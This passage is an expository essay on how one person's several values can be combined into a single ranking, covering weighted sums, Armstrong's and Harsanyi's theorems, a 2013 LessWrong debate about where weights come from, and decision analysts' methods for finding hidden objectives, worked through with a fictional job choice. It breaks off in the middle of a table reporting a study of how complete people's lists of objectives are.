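# Combining one person's values: where the weights come from, and whether the way of combining adds new values

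## What is being added up, and what is the disagreement?

Most people care about several things at once, and most decisions involve trade-offs between them. Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it should choose. It often represents each thing a person cares about as a separate score, then combines the scores into one ranking of the options. Decision analysts apply this approach by questioning real clients and building a model of their choice. The usual way to combine the scores is to multiply each one by a fixed weight and add the results. People disagree about whether the scores have to be combined this way, whether any other way brings in a concern the person never had, and where the weights come from.

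### A choice between jobs

Suppose a woman, Ruth, has job offers from a bank, a hospital and a town council. She cares only about her income, time with her family and whether the work does anyone any good. We can score each of these with a function that gives every outcome a number from 0 to 100. For income, 0 stands for £30,000 a year and 100 for £80,000, so a point is worth £500. For family time, 0 stands for 10 hours a week and 100 for 30, so an hour is worth five points. Usefulness has no natural unit, so Ruth has to rate the jobs herself. A function that scores one thing she cares about for its own sake is called a *subvalue*.

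An *aggregation rule* turns the scores on all the subvalues into one overall score. The rule at issue here is the *weighted sum*, also known as linear aggregation:

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

The v's are Ruth's subvalues, and the w's are fixed numbers called *weights*. Here are her three offers under two sets of weights, in the order income, family time, useful work.

| Job | Income | Family time | Useful work | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
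|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 90 (£75,000) | 20 (14 hours) | 30 | 57 | 50 |
| Hospital | 40 (£50,000) | 60 (22 hours) | 80 | 54 | 56 |
| Council | 30 (£45,000) | 50 (20 hours) | 80 | 46 | 48 |

Ruth can reject the council's offer without using any weights. The hospital pays more, leaves her more time and is just as useful, so moving from the council's offer to the hospital's is a *Pareto improvement*, which is a change that makes at least one subvalue better and none worse. Any set of positive weights will rank the hospital above the council. Neither the bank nor the hospital is a Pareto improvement on the other, so their ranking depends on the weights, and a fairly small change in the weights reverses it.

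Ruth may well be able to say how much salary she would give up for another hour a week at home, even if she is unlikely to arrive at a weight of 0.3 on family time by introspection. The ratio of her weights on family time and income expresses that trade-off. With weights of 0.5 on income and 0.3 on family time, a point of family time is worth 0.6 of a point of income. An hour is five points of family time, so it is worth three points of income, or £1,500 a year. With equal weights of 0.4, the same hour is worth £2,500. If the weight on useful work stays at 0.2, the bank and the hospital tie when an hour is worth about £1,790. Asking for Ruth's weights therefore amounts to asking for her rates of exchange, which stay the same if all the weights are doubled.

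A weight also has meaning only relative to the scale it multiplies. If Ruth's income scale had run from £30,000 to £130,000, a point would have been worth £1,000, and she would have needed twice the weight on income to express the same trade-offs. So the question "How important is money to you, from 0 to 1?" has no definite answer until someone fixes the scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, introduces weights as scaling factors, then drops them from the notation by including each one in its subvalue. The score for a large flat then already reflects how much size matters compared with cost and location.

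The same textbook shows how easily a list of values can go wrong before anyone has chosen a weight. A person compares a small, central, expensive flat with a large, cheaper one in the suburbs. Scoring location, size and cost gives the central flat −2 and the suburban flat 0. The person adds two more lines, for the short commute and for being able to get up later, and the central flat now wins by 0 to −2. The extra lines count the good location again, because a short commute and a later alarm are part of what makes it good. If Ruth wants a short commute only because it gets her home earlier, it belongs in her score for family time rather than on its own line.

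A subvalue also differs from how pleased Ruth would be to hear a piece of news. Learning that her next job will pay £75,000 might dismay her, since jobs like that tend to come with long hours. Her income subvalue leaves out such inferences and measures what the money contributes when her family time and the usefulness of the work are held fixed.

So far Ruth has known what each job would give her. Now a start-up offers her a job with 18 hours a week for her family (40 points) and work she rates at 70. The salary will be £80,000 if the firm does well and £30,000 if it does badly, which she thinks are equally likely. This is a *lottery*, a set of outcomes each with a probability. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the good outcome scores 76 and the bad one 26. The *expected utility* of the offer is the probability-weighted average of those scores, 51, which is lower than the scores for the bank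 and the hospital. Ruth would also get 51 if she averaged the income scores first (50 points) and then took the weighted sum, because the two procedures always agree when the scores are combined by a weighted sum.

Averaging makes sense only if the scores already reflect her attitude to risk. On the scale above, an even chance of £30,000 or £80,000 is as good as £55,000 for certain. If Ruth prefers the certain £55,000, her income score has to rise faster at low salaries than at high ones. The number of pounds an hour is worth to her would then depend on her salary, even though her weights stayed the same.

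The standard argument for ranking lotteries by expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It involves four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries: she can compare any two lotteries, her preferences never run in a circle, small enough changes in probability do not change a strict preference, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which she prefers. If her preferences satisfy these conditions, then some utility function exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries in this way satisfies the four conditions.

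The theorem gives Ruth one utility function over whole outcomes. It does not mention income, family or usefulness, and it leaves open whether the function splits into subvalues, let alone whether it is a weighted sum of them.

### The exchange of January 2013

The dispute over weights took its present form in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post, by a user writing as Nisan, objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result doesn't help people who violate its conditions, as real people do. Nisan's example is someone who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. Any utility function she adopts will conflict with at least one of those preferences, so it is unclear why she should adopt one.

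Nisan proposed to start from a list of what she cares about, which included her own welfare, her family's welfare, everyone's total welfare, the continued existence of human civilization and the total welfare of all mammals. She then used a theorem credited to the LessWrong writer Stuart Armstrong. The theorem is that, under certain assumptions, a person whose way of deciding does not maximise any weighted sum of such values could get more of one without getting less of any other. Once she has chosen weights, the ratio of any two is the rate at which she should be willing to trade, so an hour of her time is worth a definite number of dollars.

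In the comments, Wei Dai objected that Nisan could not tell people to start using such a sum without first saying how to choose the weights. Dai said one could choose a course of action that is acceptable under all one's values and then work backwards to weights that would have led to it, but by then the decision would already be made. He added that he could not write his values down as functions because he had no introspective access to them. Nisan conceded that the theorem does not help anyone work out their weights.

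Another commenter denied that the same objection was a problem for theory, writing that the weights are "descriptive, not prescriptive". The commenter said they have to come from *elicitation*, the structured questioning by which an analyst obtains a person's objectives, utilities and weights, and that the difficulties there lie in human psychology rather than in the mathematics. When asked whether this meant that people already maximise a weighted sum, even though the post was meant to persuade people who do not, the commenter replied that people have preferences that *could* be consistently combined, but are bad at combining them because the computation is hard.

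The commenter then granted that the method is "(sort of) prescriptive". If a person's way of combining values is not equivalent to a weighted sum, it introduces new subvalues, which is "probably a bug".

### Three claims in one answer

That short answer contains three claims, and it is possible to hold any one of them without the others.

The most general claim is that theory fixes the form of the rule, and that Ruth's overall ranking ought to match some weighted sum of her subvalues. The commenter asked only for equivalence, so Ruth need not do any arithmetic. She could trust her gut or follow her grandmother's advice, as long as some fixed set of weights would have produced the same choices. A person can reject this claim and still think Ruth is the only authority on her own trade-offs. Perhaps an hour with her family is worth more to her when she has money to spend on it. Her income and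 family time would then interact, and no fixed weight on family time would be right.

The claim that the weights are facts about the person is separate from the claim that her values combine as a weighted sum. The commenter's example, from Nisan's list, was how much everyone's total welfare should count against the survival of civilization. On this view, the answer depends on the trade-offs the person is willing to make, and theory cannot settle it. Theory can establish little more than that the weights should be positive, because a value with a weight of zero would never affect her preferences and so would not be one of her values. One could accept the weighted sum but reject this view. For example, if a utilitarian holds that a stranger's welfare counts exactly as much as one's own, her theory fixes at least one ratio of weights, whatever trade-offs the person is now willing to make.

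The commenter and Wei Dai also partly talk past each other here. "Descriptive" is a good answer if there is something to describe. Ruth can report what an hour is worth to her if she has a stable answer, but the would-be mermaid's choices contradict one another, and weights that fit two of them will not fit the third. The commenter replies that people have a consistent set of underlying preferences and only the computation fails. That claim about human psychology might be false, in which case Wei Dai's question about how to pick the weights is still open.

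The last claim is that any rule other than a weighted sum adds a value. Suppose Ruth ranks jobs by their lowest score. The hospital comes first with 40, then the council with 30, then the bank with 20, and a larger salary from the bank would make no difference. She now seems to be pursuing something like balance among her three concerns, which was not on her list. On the commenter's view, the rule added it. The commenter also allowed that Ruth may instead have mistakenly listed two related subvalues as distinct when she should have scored them together. The first diagnosis calls for changing her rule, and the second for changing her list.

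### Two uses of "prescriptive"

The word "prescriptive" was used in two senses on that page. Nisan had called von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem descriptive rather than prescriptive because it shows what follows if a person satisfies its conditions, but gives no reason to satisfy them. The commenter applied the same contrast to the weights, meaning that they describe a person's trade-offs rather than determine them.

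Decision analysts have a third usage, with three terms instead of two, familiar from *Decision Making*, a volume that David Bell, Howard Raiffa and Amos Tversky edited in 1988. Descriptive work studies how people actually decide, mistakes included. Normative work studies how an ideally consistent agent would decide. Prescriptive work is meant to help real people, with their limited time and attention, decide better. In that vocabulary, an analyst who questions Ruth about hours and salaries is doing prescriptive work, even though the weights the analyst is looking for are descriptive in the commenter's sense. A decision analyst could therefore misread "descriptive, not prescriptive" as a prediction of what Ruth will do without help.

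From here on, the two words apply to weights, in the commenter's sense. *Descriptive weights* reflect the trade-offs a person is actually willing to make. *Prescriptive weights* are those she should use according to some theory or standard, whatever trade-offs she now makes. Suppose Ruth would give up at most £1,500 a year for another hour a week at home. The bank then ranks higher on her descriptive weights. On a moral theory under which she owes her children more than that, her prescriptive weights would value the hour more highly, and the hospital would rank higher once that value exceeded roughly £1,790.

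## Why would a person's values have to combine as a weighted sum?

Descriptive and prescriptive weights both presuppose that Ruth should add up her subvalues. The main argument for adding them up is that a person who does otherwise can end up with less of everything she cares about. This argument rests on two theorems. The first, which Nisan credits to Stuart Armstrong, concerns what a person could get by choosing differently. The second, from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), concerns what form a person's overall preferences can take if they respect each of the things that matter.

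### A coin flip that beats a compromise

Suppose Ruth has three new offers that are equally useful and differ only in income and family time. On the scales used so far, offer A scores (10, 0), which is £35,000 a year and 10 hours a week with her family. Offer B scores (0, 10), or £30,000 and 12 hours. Offer C scores (4, 4), or £32,000 and 10.8 hours. None of them is a Pareto improvement on another, and C looks like a sensible compromise.

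But Ruth could also flip a coin to choose between A and B. She would then have an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 on each subvalue, so her expected scores would be (5, 5), which is better than C on both subvalues.

No weights select C. With weights w₁ and w₂, A scores 10w₁, B scores 10w₂ and C scores 4w₁ + 4w₂. The average of A's and B's scores is 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is more than C's score unless both weights are zero. The higher of A's and B's scores is at least their average, so it is also more than C's.

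If C had scored (6, 6) instead, the coin flip would not have beaten it. Equal weights would have selected C, as would any pair in which neither weight is more than one and a half times the other.

### Armstrong's theorem

The theorem is about *policies*, which are plans for the rest of Ruth's life. A policy specifies what she will do, or the probability of each action, after anything she might observe. Its score on a subvalue is the expected value of that subvalue if she follows the policy. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available policy is a Pareto improvement on it.

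The theorem assumes that for any two policies and any probability λ, there is a third policy whose score on every subvalue is λ times the first policy's score plus (1 − λ) times the second's. Nisan calls this the convexity property. Ruth can satisfy it by choosing at random today which of the two plans to follow.

**Theorem.** If policies can be mixed by chance, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ for some weights that are nonnegative and not all zero.

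The last condition is needed because every policy maximises a sum whose weights are all zero. Nisan adopts a weighted sum because, by the contrapositive, a policy that maximises no sum meeting these conditions leaves a Pareto improvement available.

With two subvalues, a picture is enough for the proof. We can plot each policy as a point, with its income score x on the horizontal axis and its family-time score y on the vertical axis. Let P = (a, b) be a Pareto-optimal policy.

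1. Since policies can be mixed, Ruth can reach every point on the straight line between any two points she can reach.

2. Any reachable point to the right of P offers more income. It must also offer less family time, or else it would be a Pareto improvement. Divide the family time lost by the income gained to get a price for a point of income. Let k be the lowest such price (strictly, the greatest lower bound, since there may be no lowest one). It cannot be negative.

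3. A point to the left of P offers less income. It may offer more family time, but at most k for each point of income given up. To see why, suppose some point L on the left offered more than k. Some point R on the right would then have a price below L's rate, and the line from L to R would pass directly above P. Ruth could reach the point where it did so, which has P's income and more family time. P would not be Pareto-optimal.

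4. Now draw the line through P that falls by k for every unit it moves to the right. By steps 2 and 3, no reachable point to either side of P lies above it. Nor does any point with the same income as P, because P is Pareto-optimal.

5. On that line, kx + y = ka + b. Every policy therefore has kx + y ≤ ka + b, which means that P maximises the weighted sum with weight k on income and 1 on family time.

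6. If there are no reachable points to the right of P, then P already has the highest income available. It maximises the sum with weight 1 on income and 0 on family time.

Mathematicians call the line in step 4 a supporting line, because it touches the set of reachable points at P and has the whole set on one side. Its slope is Ruth's rate of exchange. With C at (6, 6), moving towards A loses 1.5 points of family time per point of income gained, and moving towards B gains about 0.67 points of family time per point of income given up, so a line through C with any slope between those two rates is a supporting line. With C at (4, 4), the two rates are swapped. The slope would have to be at most 0.67 and at least 1.5, which is impossible, and C sits in a dent that mixing A and B fills in.

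Nisan's *Proof of fungibility theorem* covers any finite number of subvalues, but not an infinite list. It replaces the line with a hyperplane, the counterpart of a line in more dimensions. It does not guarantee that a Pareto-optimal policy exists, since Ruth might always be able to do slightly better. One does exist if the set of reachable scores is bounded and includes its edges.

The mathematics was not new in 2013. Nisan described it as virtually the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics under another interpretation. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) trace the version with people in place of subvalues to a standard economics textbook, and they examine weights of zero. Any policy that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies can be reached only if at least one weight is zero.

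Suppose Ruth can reach every nonnegative pair of scores for income (x) and family time (y) with x² + y² ≤ 100. The point (10, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but from there she could gain one point of family time by giving up about 0.05 points of income, and a smaller gain would take even less income per point. If she maximized a weighted sum with any positive weight on family time, she would therefore choose a different point.

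The LessWrong commenter thinks a subvalue with zero weight is not really a subvalue. Someone who therefore insists on positive weights loses a few policies at the edges that the Pareto test alone would allow. That seems a small loss, since at those edges she would be refusing family time she could have by giving up almost nothing.

### Harsanyi's theorem, applied to one person

Harsanyi's theorem is about a society and its members. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions. The first two are that each member's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility and that the overall ranking does too. The third is that if every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking, and it puts that lottery strictly higher if any member does. When these conditions hold, the overall ranking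 matches a sum of the members' utilities, each measured on a suitable scale. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, writes the result as a weighted sum plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

To apply this to Ruth, put her subvalues in place of the members and her all-things-considered ranking in place of society's.

If two lotteries have the same expected score on every subvalue, the Pareto condition applies in both directions, so Ruth must be indifferent between them. Her overall utility therefore depends only on the list of expected scores. An equal mixture of two lotteries has an expected score on each subvalue halfway between theirs. Its overall utility is also halfway between theirs, because Ruth's overall ranking obeys expected utility. Other proportions work the same way. A function that behaves like this is linear, so her overall utility must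 be a weighted sum of the expected scores, with fixed weights, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) contains a full proof that also relies on indifference, and notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which prompted a variety of later proofs.

The lowest-score rule shows how the conditions can fail. Suppose Ruth ranks lotteries by the *expected value of her lowest score*. C gets 4. The coin flip between A and B gets 0, because one of the two scores is 0 whichever way the coin lands. So she prefers C, even though the coin flip has a higher expected score on each subvalue. This preference violates the Pareto condition, although she obeys expected utility.

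She might instead rank lotteries by their *lowest expected score*. The coin flip gets 5, C gets 4, and A and B get 0. She picks a Pareto-optimal option, but she ranks the coin flip above both of the offers it mixes, which expected utility does not allow. Equal weights would permit her to choose the coin flip, as Armstrong's theorem requires, but they would rate A and B just as highly.

Harsanyi's theorem differs from Armstrong's, though some commenters thought they were the same. Harsanyi assumes an overall ranking that already obeys expected utility, while Armstrong starts from the subvalues alone and derives a reason to act as if one had such a ranking. Nisan's would-be mermaid has preferences that run in a circle, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to her, but Armstrong's does if there are things she wants more of.

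Harsanyi's stronger assumption yields one set of weights for every comparison Ruth could make. Armstrong's theorem only yields weights for one policy chosen from one set of options, so someone who decides afresh each time the options change may need new weights each time.

Nobody's preferences will satisfy Harsanyi's conditions exactly, but his result is still useful when the Pareto condition holds only approximately. Suppose Ruth sometimes prefers an option that is no better on any subvalue, but never by more than ε on her overall utility scale. Nascimento proves that her overall utility then differs from some weighted sum by at most ε/2 for every option. This result still requires her overall ranking to obey expected utility theory.

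### What Ruth has to accept

Both theorems require each subvalue to have its own expected utility. Ruth, for example, must be willing to rank gambles over family time by their average score when everything else is held fixed. She can still be cautious about risk in the ordinary way, because a suitable scale can reflect that caution. Treating a 1% chance as though it were 5% would violate the requirement.

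One commenter pointed out that a person with inconsistent preferences about "my welfare" cannot include it in the sum. The commenter proposed splitting it into smaller parts until each is consistent, then using the theorem to combine them. That may work, but it assumes that the splitting eventually produces consistent parts.

Chance mixtures also have to be available, though Ruth doesn't have to use them. If she can't randomise, C at (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal among her three offers, but no weights select it.

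The most demanding assumption is in a footnote to Nisan's post. Whenever the options have equal expected scores on all of Ruth's other subvalues, she must choose the one with the highest expected score on the remaining subvalue. Without this assumption, a coin flip with expected scores of (5, 5) would not necessarily be better by Ruth's own values than C, which offers only (4, 4). The assumption applies even when the other subvalues vary, as long as their expected scores are equal, so it is stronger than one that applies only when they are fixed. It can fail when the value of one thing depends on how much she has of another, as with food and water.

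Harsanyi's theorems also assume that the probabilities are given, which matters more for societies than for individuals. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorems hold under risk, where this is true, but do not extend to uncertainty, where it is not. Under uncertainty, the members of a society may disagree about how likely things are. Ruth mostly avoids this problem, because her concern for her income and her concern for her family do not come with separate opinions about whether the start-up will fail.

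She does not escape it entirely, because her beliefs change over time. After Wei Dai and others raised the point, Nisan added a note to the post conceding that a policy might look like a Pareto improvement today even though it did not yesterday. Nisan did not know whether a person should use her present beliefs or her earlier ones.

### Neither theorem supplies the weights

The proof of Armstrong's theorem supports Wei Dai's complaint that the weights come only after the decision, since it starts with P and derives k from it. Diffractor uses the same construction for two-player games in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, drawing the set of outcomes the players can reach, choosing a point on its frontier, and working back to the weight each player must have had.

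Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes that Ruth already has a complete ranking of lotteries. She could recover her weights from that ranking, but she would already know what to choose.

Suppose again that Ruth can reach any nonnegative scores with x² + y² ≤ 100, and that her present policy gets her only (4, 4). Maximising with equal weights would take her to about (7.1, 7.1), and giving family time twice the weight of income would take her to about (4.5, 8.9). Either would leave her better off on both subvalues. She could value a point of income at anything from 0.44 to 2.29 points of family time and still get no less of either than she has now. The theorem shows that her present policy is wasteful, but it doesn't determine which exchange rate in this fivefold range to use.

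Following the theorem's rules can even lead to a worse outcome than breaking them. One commenter imagined three outcomes, A, B and C, that score 100, 99.99 and 99.98 on one value, and 0, 50 and 45 on each of nine others. A is Pareto-optimal and C is not, because B beats C on every value, but almost anyone would still choose C over A. Equal weights would pick B, which is presumably the right answer, but the theorem doesn't justify using equal weights.

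*Gains from trade*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to find a single way of settling negotiations or merging competing moral theories. It seemed clear to the participants that everyone should maximise a weighted sum, but they found problems with every way of choosing the weights.

### Fairness and the last candy

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes two long debates that followed Harsanyi's theorem, one about equity and one about the theorem's ethical meaning. Both also apply to a single person's values, though not with the same force.

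The debate about equity goes back to Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. In the LessWrong version, somebody has one candy left and could give it to Alice or to Bob. The two options seem equally good, but flipping a coin seems better than either because it gives both people a fair chance. However, the expected utility of the coin flip is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, and an average can't be higher than both. Anyone who strictly prefers the coin flip therefore seems to violate expected utility theory.

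Mongin notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994) that Amartya Sen developed the criticism in 1970 and that Harsanyi responded in 1975. Harsanyi held that a society must be at least as rational as its members, so its ranking must obey the same axioms as theirs. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that being fair to Alice and Bob is different from being consistent.

A commenter on Nisan's post gave a better reply, which is to include the coin flip in the outcome. "Alice gets the candy because I felt like it" and "Alice gets the candy because she won the toss" are different histories of the world, and a utility function can score the second one higher. Preferring the coin flip is then consistent with expected utility. But expected utility now rules out much less, since almost any pattern of choice is consistent with it if outcomes can include every detail of how the person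 chose.

Nisan could not accept this reply, because it interferes with mixing. If the options are scored by Alice's enjoyment, Bob's enjoyment and fairness, giving the candy to Alice scores (10, 0, 0) and giving it to Bob scores (0, 10, 0). The convexity property requires a mixture that scores exactly (5, 5, 0), but an actual coin flip might score (5, 5, 10) because it is fair. Nisan therefore stipulated that the person has a source of randomness that doesn't affect any subvalue. Nisan then treated the agent and its coin as outside the world, so that the agent could not have preferences about how it decides.

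That stipulation is stronger than a weighted sum requires. In the setting that Che and colleagues use, a mixture may score higher than the average of its parts, and the supporting line still exists. Suppose Alice gets the candy with probability p, and fairness scores 40p(1 − p), which is 10 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. With equal weights on all three subvalues, the total is 10p + 10(1 − p) + 40p(1 − p), which is 10 if either child is certain to get the candy and 20 at p = ½.

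So a weighted sum can strictly prefer the coin flip. But the sum is then no longer an expected utility over who gets the candy, because fairness depends on the chances themselves. Diamond's argument is a much stronger objection to assuming expected utility than to adding values together.

The strength of the objection also depends on what the subvalues are. Ruth does not owe her income and her family time an equal chance of winning, but the objection is serious when some of her subvalues are the welfare of different people, as several were on Nisan's list.

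### What the numbers measure

Sen and the economist John Weymark challenged Harsanyi on what the utilities in his sum measure. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between a salary of £50,000 for certain and an even chance of £30,000 or £80,000. If £30,000 has a utility of 0 and £80,000 a utility of 100, then £50,000 must have a utility of 50. But when she thinks about the life she could lead on each salary, she might judge that £50,000 gets her only 40% of the way from the worst to the best. On that view, £50,000 has a utility of 50 because she is cautious about gambling. Both scales put the salaries in the same order, and the theorems don't show that the 50 measures how much good the money does her.

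Harsanyi wanted to show that overall good is the sum of people's well-being. According to Sen and Weymark, he showed only that it is a sum of expected-utility numbers. If those numbers grew with the square root of well-being, for example, a gain for someone badly off would add more to his sum than an equal gain for someone well off. Utilitarians reject the view that gains for the badly off matter more, which philosophers call prioritarianism.

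Harsanyi seems never to have seen the problem. He accused Sen of accepting the utilitarian formula while using terminology that disguised it. Greaves agrees that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but thinks he had some excuse. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out one exact scale among the candidates. In her view, Harsanyi was entitled to propose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism is true when well-being is measured on it, so the dispute is about the meaning of a word. This defence is reasonable if Ruth's figure of 40% is only a manner of speaking, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the figure is a fact about her life.

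The objection matters little for Ruth's choice of job, because a weighted sum of expected-utility scores ranks her lotteries correctly whatever the scores measure. The objection does limit what she can conclude from her weights. She can use them to work out which gambles and exchanges she would accept, but she needs a further argument to show that they also measure how much good each thing does her.

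The choice of scale also resolves one apparent counterexample to the weighted sum. If the first few hours with her family matter more to Ruth than later ones, the sum can use a curved function of hours, such as a logarithm, as a commenter on Nisan's post suggested for a similar case.

Greaves accepts another criticism of Harsanyi, that he established at most a *weighted* form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi's theorem uses a separate utility scale for each person and provides no common unit for comparing them, so it cannot show that everyone's well-being counts equally. This is a problem for a utilitarian but not for Ruth. She has no reason to expect income and family time to count equally, and how much of one she would give up for the other provides the comparison that Harsanyi lacked.

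## Does any other rule bring in a value the person did not have?

The LessWrong commenter's claim that any other rule introduces a new subvalue rests on the contrapositive of Harsanyi's theorem. If Ruth's overall utility is not a weighted sum of her subvalues plus a constant, there are two lotteries that score the same on each of her subvalues but differ in overall utility. Her preference between them therefore seems to come from something other than those subvalues.

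### Finding the two lotteries

The argument is easiest to follow when there are finitely many outcomes. Each subvalue and the overall utility U can then be written as a list with one number for each outcome.

1. Suppose no weights and constant make U equal to w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + c. A standard result in linear algebra then guarantees that there is another list, z, also with one number for each outcome. If we multiply z by any subvalue, outcome by outcome, and add up the products, we get 0. We also get 0 if we do this with a list of 1s, but not if we do it with U.

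2. Because z gives 0 with the list of 1s, its entries add up to 0. Its positive entries therefore have the same total as its negative entries without their minus signs. Divide every entry by that total. The positive entries are now the probabilities of one lottery, and the negative entries, without their minus signs, are the probabilities of another.

3. These two lotteries have the same expected score on every subvalue, because z gives 0 with each subvalue. They have different expected overall utilities, because z does not give 0 with U.

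Suppose Ruth lists a left glove and a right glove as two separate things she wants. She scores each glove 1 if she has it and 0 if she doesn't, and her overall utility is the product of the two scores.

| Outcome | Left glove | Right glove | Product | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The positive entries of z give a lottery in which Ruth gets both gloves or neither, at even odds. The negative entries give a lottery in which she gets exactly one glove, equally likely to be either. She has a 50% chance of each glove in both lotteries, so each subvalue has an expected score of 0.5 in both. The expected product of the scores is 0.5 in the first lottery and 0 in the second.

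So far Ruth has only broken a tie, but the product rule can also make her choose a lottery that is worse on both subvalues. Suppose the first lottery now gives a 0.45 chance of both gloves and a 0.55 chance of neither. Its expected score on each glove is 0.45, while the second lottery's is 0.5. The product rule still favours the first lottery, by 0.45 to 0. It would favour even a 1% chance of the pair over the certainty of a single glove. Someone who follows this rule will accept a lower chance of getting each glove in order to have the gloves together.

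A broken tie can be turned into an outright conflict like this whenever some change would make every subvalue worse. Mixing a small enough chance of that change into the favoured lottery lowers its score on every subvalue but still leaves it with the higher overall utility. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* made the corresponding claim that if two people pool their money to buy a lottery ticket, their joint ranking will include preferences they both reject unless it is a weighted sum of their individual rankings, with nonnegative weights.

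### What the rule adds

In the glove case, the product rule adds the value of having both gloves, which is easy to name. If Ruth lists it as a third subvalue, the product becomes a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the new item and 0 on each separate glove.

The rule of ranking jobs by their lowest score works similarly. With two scores x and y, the lower one is equal to

½x + ½y − ½|x − y|

which is their average minus half the gap between them. On income and family time alone, the bank scores 90 and 20. Its average is 55 and half the gap is 35, which leaves 20. The hospital scores 40 and 60, so it gets 50 minus 10, or 40. Ruth's rule is therefore a weighted sum of income, family time and a third item that counts against lopsided jobs. This gives an exact meaning to the suspicion that she was pursuing balance.

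However, the lower score also equals x minus any amount by which x exceeds y. On this second reading, Ruth gives full weight to income and none to family time for its own sake, but dislikes her income score exceeding her family-time score. Both readings rank every job and every lottery the same way, so we can't tell from her choices which is right. The algebra shows only that her list leaves something out, not what it is.

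With few outcomes, a hidden value may be impossible to detect. Suppose Ruth is certain to get at least one glove. On the three remaining outcomes, the product equals the left-glove score plus the right-glove score minus 1. That is a weighted sum plus a constant, so no pair of lotteries over these outcomes can reveal that she is using a product. In general, a weighted sum of n subvalues plus a constant has n + 1 adjustable numbers, which is enough to fit almost any overall utilities for up to n + 1 outcomes. Ruth has three subvalues for jobs, so almost any overall scores for four jobs would match some weighted sum plus a constant, although some of the weights might be negative. An observer would need her overall scores for more than four jobs to find a hidden value in them.

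### What else could explain it

The LessWrong commenter first suspected the rule. Decision analysts had met the problem much earlier and tended to suspect the list of objectives. *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives* (Keeney, 1981) advises analysts who find that preferences about one objective depend on another to work out why. They can then divide the measures into components or replace them with measures that depend less on one another.

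The chapter on uncovering hidden objectives in his book *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) gives two usual explanations. Either the person has overlooked a *fundamental objective*, something she wants for its own sake in the decision at hand, or she has treated *means objectives* as fundamental. A means objective is something she wants because it leads to something else.

*Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives an example of the first explanation. People who develop air pollution standards have usually focused on pollutant concentrations. Asking the people affected what they value would also bring up health, visibility and jobs. Two standards with equal concentrations might differ on all three.

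Some people also conceal an objective on purpose. Richards (2009), in *Creating Multi Objective Value Functions from Non-Independent Values*, quotes Keeney's distinction between objectives that a complicated decision obscures and those that someone obscures intentionally. Suppose that whenever two jobs tie on income, family time and useful work, Ruth takes the one with the better-known employer. She may care about prestige and prefer not to say so. An analyst who knew only the jobs' scores on those three values could not explain her preference with any set of weights.

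The second explanation fits the gloves, since Ruth presumably wants them because she wants warm hands. Keeney's own example of means and ends is about carbon monoxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency could aim to reduce emissions, concentrations in the air, people's exposure or effects on health. If it listed low concentrations and small numbers of people nearby as separate goals, the two would interact, because a high concentration does little harm where there is nobody to breathe it. Scoring the health effects instead would remove that interaction.

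The commenter's footnote about two subvalues that a person wrongly lists as distinct is close to this second explanation. Scoring the two together sometimes corrects the mistake. Richards describes a model for US Army base closures that combined the floor area of teaching buildings with their quality, so that a square foot counted for more in a better building. The developers could not find a similar formula for some of their other measures. In Richards's own method, the decision maker values combinations of levels directly, and the resulting joint score replaces the two separate scores in the weighted sum.

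People can also make the opposite mistake of listing two values as one. Richards discusses a model for choosing among proposed defences against improvised explosive devices, such as roadside bombs. After scoring 30 proposals, the team that built the model concluded that "technical risk" covered both whether a defence was likely to work and how far anyone had proven it.

A third possibility is that the list is right but one of its subvalues is on the wrong scale. For example, Ruth is cautious about money, but her income score is proportional to pounds. A new scale would fix that, but it cannot help with the gloves. Each glove has only two levels, so rescaling only changes two numbers, which a weight and a constant could already do.

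Under these explanations, the analyst can add "having both gloves" or "warm hands" to the list, so that a weighted sum fits Ruth's preference and she can go on choosing the pair. If the commenter is right that the rule has a bug, she should instead stop choosing the pair and change her preference to fit a weighted sum.

### How much people leave off their lists

If people's lists are usually incomplete, a preference that the list cannot explain is weak evidence against a rule. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how complete such lists are. They asked business students to write down every objective relevant to an important decision of their own. The students then ticked all the objectives that mattered to them on a master list, and matched these to the ones they had written down. Any ticked item without a match was an objective they recognised as relevant but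 had not come up with on their own.

The first two studies were about choosing a business school, a decision the participants had already made. The third was about a summer internship that the students had not yet chosen. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

| | Business school, full-time students | Business school, executive students | Summer internship |
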